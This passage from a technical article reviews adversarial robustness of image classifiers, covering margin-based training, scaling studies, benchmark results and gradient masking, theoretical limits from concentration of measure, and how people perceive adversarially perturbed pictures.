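where ∇m is the gradient with respect to the pixels. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, raising the score by 1 lengthens the ℓ2 margin from 2 to 2.2.

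Moving the boundary away from one picture can move it towards another. Suppose two pictures from different classes lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, at distances of 0.4 and 1.6. For both to withstand every perturbation up to a fixed ε of 0.5, the boundary has to move just over 0.1 away from the nearer picture. Real training at that ε would keep pushing the boundary after that, but more weakly, because the loss falls only a little once a picture is safe. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training stops enlarging a margin only when it exceeds a set ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, it would keep moving the boundary until both margins were 1. Pictures that the network mislabels have no margin to enlarge, so MMA trains on them with the ordinary loss.

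Large-margin losses avoid the search. They estimate the distance with the linear formula and penalise a picture if the estimate is below a target γ:

max(0, γ − m / ‖∇m‖_q)

This needs much less computation, but like DeepFool's first step, it can badly overestimate the distance to a curved boundary. A network can also satisfy the penalty through gradient masking, where its gradient is small at the training pictures but errors remain nearby. Networks trained this way therefore need careful testing with attacks that don't rely on the linear estimate.

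Risse and colleagues tested five small networks with PGD and found that adding maximum-margin regularisation to adversarial training lowered the failure rate at 8/255 but raised it slightly at 1/255. The regularisation seems to have lengthened the longer margins and shortened the shortest ones, although a stronger attack might give a different result.

Simply raising ε in training soon stops working. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, almost certainly retrained for each ε. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at ε = 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

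### Data, model size and compute

The largest gains on CIFAR-10 in recent years have come from training bigger networks for longer on synthetic pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the gains depend on each ingredient. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million pictures, from seven generators that differed in realism. One of their fits is

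loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are.

For a fixed amount of compute, this formula gives the best split between network size N and number of pictures D. With realistic pictures, the best N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best D as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and the number of pictures about 3.3 times as large.

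By this rule, the previous record network was too large for its training compute. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same compute. The paper's best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, a limit Bartoldson and colleagues link to attacked pictures that people also misread. It predicts that matching people would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the compute of their best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude deserves little confidence. The formula also includes a constant, E, that sets a floor on the loss. Another of their fits, a plain power law, has no floor and predicts a clearly lower loss at 10²⁵ operations.

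The formula describes WideResNets, which transformers have since outperformed. Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (conference paper, 2025). The table includes the networks' relative compute, calculated from their training speeds. ViT-L/2 is the larger network.

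| Network | Passes through the data | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Using about three times the compute for a larger network gave nearly the same gain as using it for longer training. With only single runs, the 0.35-point difference is too small to show which is better.

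The synthetic images mattered much more. In shorter runs, a ViT-B/2 trained only on real CIFAR-10 images had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and robust accuracy to 73.77%.

All these scores are for a single budget. The rise from 70.69% to 74.97% means the share of pictures with measured margins above 8/255 grew by about four percentage points. It doesn't show whether the other margins grew, or by how much.

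### The best results so far

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in VanillaBench is 75.28%, for a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after training that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. This makes the network's output flat in places, so the gradient may mislead an attack.

This appears to have happened on CIFAR-100, which has pictures like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network with 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When attackers replaced the MeanSparse operator's gradient with a smoother approximation, APGD lowered the network's robust accuracy to 42.25%. The same network without MeanSparse has 42.66%, so the apparent gain disappeared.

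A stronger attack may also have lowered MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which had 73.71% under AutoAttack. That ranking would make sense if the MeanSparse result had fallen below theirs. The transformer's 74.97% is then the highest figure not open to this doubt, although the group that trained the transformer reported it.

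The highest figure in VanillaBench for ImageNet at 4/255 is 62.12%, for a transformer that also uses MeanSparse. This figure needs the same check before anyone treats it as a record.

The networks above all choose from a fixed list of labels. CLIP-type networks choose the written description that best matches a picture, so their margins also depend on the descriptions supplied, and a margin means little without the full list of them. *Margin-Drop Coordinates* compares pretrained image encoders at a fixed ε, which does not give their margins.

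### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom report the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last two columns give the robust networks' average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first from an ordinary network of the same or a related design and then from the best ordinary network on record.

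| Data set and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Against a similar design | Against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −17.88 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one overstates how much accuracy is lost for robustness, because the ordinary network may have a better design and far more training data. Comparing it with an ordinary network of similar design is more useful but still rough, because about half of the matches are stand-ins. For example, Bunzel uses the accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points, while the CIFAR-10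 gaps grow slightly.

Even an exact match may not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra or synthetic images that the ordinary networks in the comparison often lacked. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from an older training recipe, although a better one exists. Both differences probably make the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

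The transformer results suggest that a shortage of data explains much of the loss of clean accuracy in robust training on CIFAR-10, though some researchers argue that the loss is inherent. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes and found them large enough that no loss is required at the usual perturbation budgets. The best transformer's clean accuracy of 95.76% is close to the 96.00% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. An ordinary transformer trained on the same synthetic pictures might do better still, so some loss may remain.

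Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and on a failure curve this loss is the difference between the starting points. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network starts 4.4 points ahead of the adversarially trained one but is 35 points behind at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, a fifth of the customary budget. The curves therefore cross below 0.1. Someone who expects no deliberate attacks would lose accuracy by using the adversarially trained network and gain nothing from its robustness.

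### Finding fragile pictures from the logit margin

Measuring an image's margin takes thousands of queries, while computing its logit margin takes one forward pass. If the two margins ranked images in the same order, the logit margin would be enough to find the fragile ones.

For a linear classifier with two classes, a picture with a larger logit margin is always farther from the nearest error, because the distance is the logit margin divided by the same ‖w‖_q for every picture. In a deep network, this can fail because the slope differs between pictures. Suppose one picture has a logit margin of 4 that falls by 8 per unit of distance on the way to the nearest error, and another has a logit margin of 3 that falls by 3. Their distances to the nearest error are 0.5 and 1, so the picture with the larger logit margin is more fragile.

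Ngnawé and colleagues introduced the term "margin consistency" in 2024 for networks in which ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They reported a strong correlation between logit margins and measured distances for many robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust training probably helps because a flatter boundary and steadier gradients make the linear formula more accurate. An ordinary network may not be margin-consistent, and one with masked gradients could wrongly appear so if the measured distances were inaccurate.

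To use the method, one would measure the margins of a few hundred pictures with a strong attack, check that the rankings by margin and by logit margin agree, and find the logit margin that corresponds to the chosen ε. This threshold applies only to the network tested, because the scale of the logits varies between networks.

The method can flag an unaltered picture whose label a small change would flip, but it poorly detects pictures that someone has already altered. An attacker who can make a larger change than misclassification requires can push the picture well past the decision boundary, as Biggio and colleagues recommended, until the wrong label also has a large logit margin.

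## How large a margin could be, and what it leaves out

The best CIFAR-10 networks still fail on about a quarter of the test pictures at 8/255. Better training may lower that share, but part of it could be unavoidable for any classifier. Several theorems give upper bounds on margins, but each assumes something about where pictures lie among all possible arrays of pixel values.

### Concentration of measure

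Most of these theorems rest on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If z is a random point from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the length of z is close to √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000.

If the space is divided in half by the sign of the first coordinate, a point's distance to the dividing surface is the absolute value of that coordinate, which is below 2 for 95% of points. In one dimension, 2 is large compared with a typical point's distance from the origin, but in 10,000 dimensions it is only 2% of that distance.

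By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no division of the space into equal halves leaves fewer points close to the other half than a flat boundary does. With any such division, if the two halves have different labels, nearly every point has a relatively small perturbation that changes its label.

### A limit for every classifier

Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, but image generators turn normally distributed points into pictures. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator g produces every picture as g(z). They also assume that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, then for every classifier

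share of pictures whose label changes within distance η ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

The bound holds even if the altered picture must also come from the generator. At η = 2L, at least 83% of the pictures change label within a distance of 2L. Scaling the pictures so that their average length matches that of z shows how small this distance is. With L = 1, it is 2% of the typical length when d = 10,000 and 20% when d = 100.

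The upper bound on the margin falls as the number of classes grows. With two equally common labels, the median distance to a change of label is at most 0.67L. With ten, the theorem's general form gives a bound of 0.36L.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100 and estimated their smoothness to get figures for real data. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the pictures change label, as a fraction of the average picture's norm. The networks' distances come from an attack.

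| Data set | Ceiling for any classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| SVHN | 36% | 1.4% | |

Even the adversarially trained network's margin was 50 times smaller than the ceiling, and a better attack could only widen that gap. With pixels between 0 and 1, a tenth of a typical CIFAR-10 image's ℓ2 norm is about 3, six times the usual perturbation budget of 0.5. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain why networks fail on perturbations that small.

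The theorem applies to people's labels too. If photographs came from a very smooth generator with very many dimensions, small changes to most of them would alter what people see. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if people are robust to small changes, such a generator must be a poor model of photographs.

### What "small" means in the 2021 result

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make no assumption about how pictures arise, because they count every possible array of pixel values. Take any class that covers at most half of these arrays. They prove that less than a share r of the class can withstand every change to

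2 + n·√((h/2)·ln(2/r))

values, where n is the width and height in pixels and h is the number of colour channels. They give a similar formula for ℓ2. For r = 1%, three channels and 256 levels per value, the formulas give these sizes:

| Picture | Values changed | Share of all values | ℓ2 size | Customary ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 92 | 3.0% | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 224 × 224 | 633 | 0.4% | 6.3 | 3.0 |

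These changes are small compared with the distance between two random arrays, which is about 23 in ℓ2 for the smaller size and 158 for the larger. But they exceed the usual budgets, by a factor of seven on the smaller pictures. They can also be plainly visible. For example, a line one pixel wide across a 224 by 224 picture changes up to 672 values, about as many as the theorem requires. Dai and Gifford cite line drawings as an example of small perturbations that carry meaning for people, and conclude that a vision system aligned with human sight shouldn't be robust to all such changes.

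Their upper bound is nearly the best possible for a theorem about all classifiers. A classifier that only checks whether a picture's average value is above mid-grey comes within a constant factor of this bound in ℓ0 and ℓ1, though it would be useless for recognising anything.

The theorem's weakness is that almost all the arrays it counts look like static. A classifier must label the static too, so photographs can be a tiny share of every class. All the photographs could therefore belong to the robust 1%, and the theorem would still hold.

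### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Another theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, covers classes spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, explain its limits. If a classifier gives a label to less than half of the cube, the share of that class which it mislabels, or which has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

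1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U = 1 and the share is already 99% at ε = 1. But if the class fills only 10^−100 of the cube, U is at least 10^100, and the formula gives no information below a distance of about 8.5. Such a small volume is not extreme, since restricting each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values to 92% of its range leaves less than 10^−100 of the cube.

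Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced the same high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and found that the volume a class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of values in an image grows. Real classes therefore do not satisfy the theorem's key assumption. Adversarial examples still became easier to make at higher resolution, on both robust and ordinary networks. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the data or from the networks' design. One possible mechanism, which does not require concentration, is that many tiny changes add up to a large change in score, as in the linear classifier with 784 equal weights.

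In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study the error under attack that remains even when the designer knows the exact distribution of the data. Suppose the more likely label switches from A to B and back again over a short distance. A classifier that follows both switches has boundaries there, and an attacker can change the label it gives to every picture near them. Ignoring the switches avoids this risk but causes more errors on unaltered pictures. Their result concerns the worst case in a family of two-class problems, and they too assume the data fill the whole cube.

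In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate the unavoidable risk from the pictures themselves. They fix a minimum rate of ordinary errors, say 5%. The errors of any classifier with at least that rate fill a region that holds at least 5% of the pictures, and every picture within ε of that region is at risk. They then search for the region that puts the fewest pictures at risk. Suppose the best possible region holds 500 of 10,000 pictures and another 300 lie within ε of it. A classifier with 5% ordinary error would then have an adversarial risk of at least 8%.

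In most of the settings studied, the best robust networks of 2019 had error rates under attack far above this estimate, so concentration can't be the only reason they were fragile. The estimate doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier to reach the limit, because finding a suitable region is easier than teaching a network to make its mistakes only there.

Two follow-ups refine the estimate. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches among regions with a flat boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds a requirement that the labels in the region be sufficiently uncertain. This excludes some regions, so it can only raise the estimated risk. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes are also large enough to allow much more robust classifiers at the usual budgets.

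### How people do on the same pictures

If people also misread the altered pictures, it is unclear whether a network should get them right. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people do, using the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled the altered pictures and then the originals. On average they got about 64% of the altered pictures right, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, got 44% of the altered pictures right.

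Assuming people can read the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. The 90.46% is only a rough guide to how readable the pictures are, because three raters from one team are a very small sample and some of the pictures are hard to read even before an attack. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack searched for changes that fool the network, not people.

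Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

This correction may be too large, because AutoAttack often uses the whole budget even when a smaller change would fool the network. A horse that people can't recognise after a perturbation of 8/255 may still be easy to recognise after one of 3/255 that also fools the network. Repeating the human test with minimal perturbations would show how many of the 727 failures can be produced with images that people still recognise.

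*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) challenges the assumption that people are highly robust to small image changes. Small perturbations computed on networks trained for robustness strongly changed the category that people saw, while those computed on ordinary networks did not. This difference would make sense if a robust network changes its answer only when a perturbation adds something that looks like the other class. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the study used high-resolution ImageNet photographs and limited the ℓ2 size of the perturbations, and that extra viewing time may not help people find the correct category.

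*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial perturbations influence people's judgements. This is a weaker claim than saying they change the label a person would give. A perturbation that makes a network call an elephant a clock may look to a person like a harmless imaging fault and still slightly shift their judgement.

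*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical. People agreed only weakly with the labels that networks gave to adversarial images, and agreement varied greatly between people and between images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and the few answers on offer. Five further experiments varied the images, the answers, the attack and the networks' training data, and agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for these factors. This doesn't contradict the result for robust networks, because that result depends heavily on the choice of network. It is still a good reason to check what answers people could choose from before accepting that an adversarial image fooled them.

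### When the correct label changes first

A margin can also be too large. Suppose erasing the bar of a handwritten 7 turns 25 pixels from white to black and leaves a 1. The ℓ2 size of that change is 5. A classifier with a margin of 6 on the original picture still labels the changed one "7", so the failure curve counts the picture as robust at size 5 even though the label is now wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately produced such cases by making small perturbations that changed a picture's class according to human labellers but not according to the network. Some of the networks had been proven robust to perturbations of that size. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed only that the network's label would stay the same, and here it should have changed.

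Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on these pictures. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a data set but are harder to change than the object. If every ship in a data set had a blue background, for example, a network could be accurate by relying on the background, and would still label a picture "ship" after someone had erased the ship.

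The ideal margin is therefore the distance at which the correct label changes. We can't measure it from the distances between existing pictures, because erasing the bar of a 7 may produce a 1 that is much closer to the original than any 1 in MNIST.

### Changes that are easy to make but large in norm

Many ordinary changes to a picture far exceed the usual budgets. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the pixel range has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, about three times the usual budget, and an ℓ2 size of 5.5, eleven times the usual one. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white, which gives an ℓ∞ size near 1. A printed patch that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph can have an ℓ2 size of up to 87, compared with a budget of 3. All three changes may leave the object easy to recognise.

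Attackers often have no reason to stay close to a particular picture. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, recolour it, or choose another photograph with the same content. The filter's operator never sees an original for comparison. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* concedes in a footnote that a limit on the perturbation's norm covers only some possible adversaries.

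The failure curve can be adapted to some of these threats by changing what the horizontal axis measures. For rotation, it could be the smallest angle at which each picture fails. Finding that angle is much easier than searching over thousands of pixel values, because a tester can try every angle in small steps. For patches, the axis could be the patch's area, though the attack would still have to search for the pattern and position. No single curve covers every threat, and robustness to one threat is weak evidence of robustness to another.

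### Failure rates in safety engineering

Safety engineers usually limit how often a system may fail in a given period. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety levels, and the strictest requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour in continuous operation.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 per hour. If every wrong label were a dangerous failure, the classifier could mislabel at most about three pictures in ten trillion. The best CIFAR-10 transformer mislabels 4.24% of test pictures without any attack, roughly 150 billion times that limit. The comparison is crude because a real system combines many pictures and most wrong labels are harmless, but those two factors would have to close a gap of eleven orders of magnitude. An ordinary test set is also too small to show that a classifier meets the limit, since showing this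 with 95% confidence would take about ten trillion independent pictures without an error.

An approach that takes less computation is to attack the classifier and divide the number of wrong labels by the computing time, which gives a failure rate in the right units. By this measure, MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks exceed the safety limits by many orders of magnitude, with or without a wide range of common defences. This is a reason for concern about the networks, but the rate is a poor estimate of how often they would fail in use. Faster hardware raises it even when the labels stay the same, and an attack finds failures that might rarely occur by chance.

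A margin can't supply the missing rate either. As with random noise, that takes a model of the changes that the system will meet.

### The margin as a minimum requirement

The best argument for measuring margins in a norm is that the test is undemanding. A change of one or two grey levels per value almost never alters what a picture shows, so almost anyone would call a changed label an error. An attacker who is free to make larger changes can also make these small ones, so a classifier with tiny margins is vulnerable to a stronger attacker too, provided the attacker controls the pixel values and can find the perturbation.

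Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that researchers have worked for years on small perturbations in CIFAR-10, which is close to a toy problem, without solving it. They worry that making much larger models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

One could reasonably object that even an undemanding test can steer research badly. Researchers who train for the largest possible margin at a large perturbation budget may get networks that keep the same label when an image has changed enough to need a different one, as Tramèr and colleagues found. This is a reason to use a smaller budget, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and to show a sample of the perturbed images to people who don't know the original labels.
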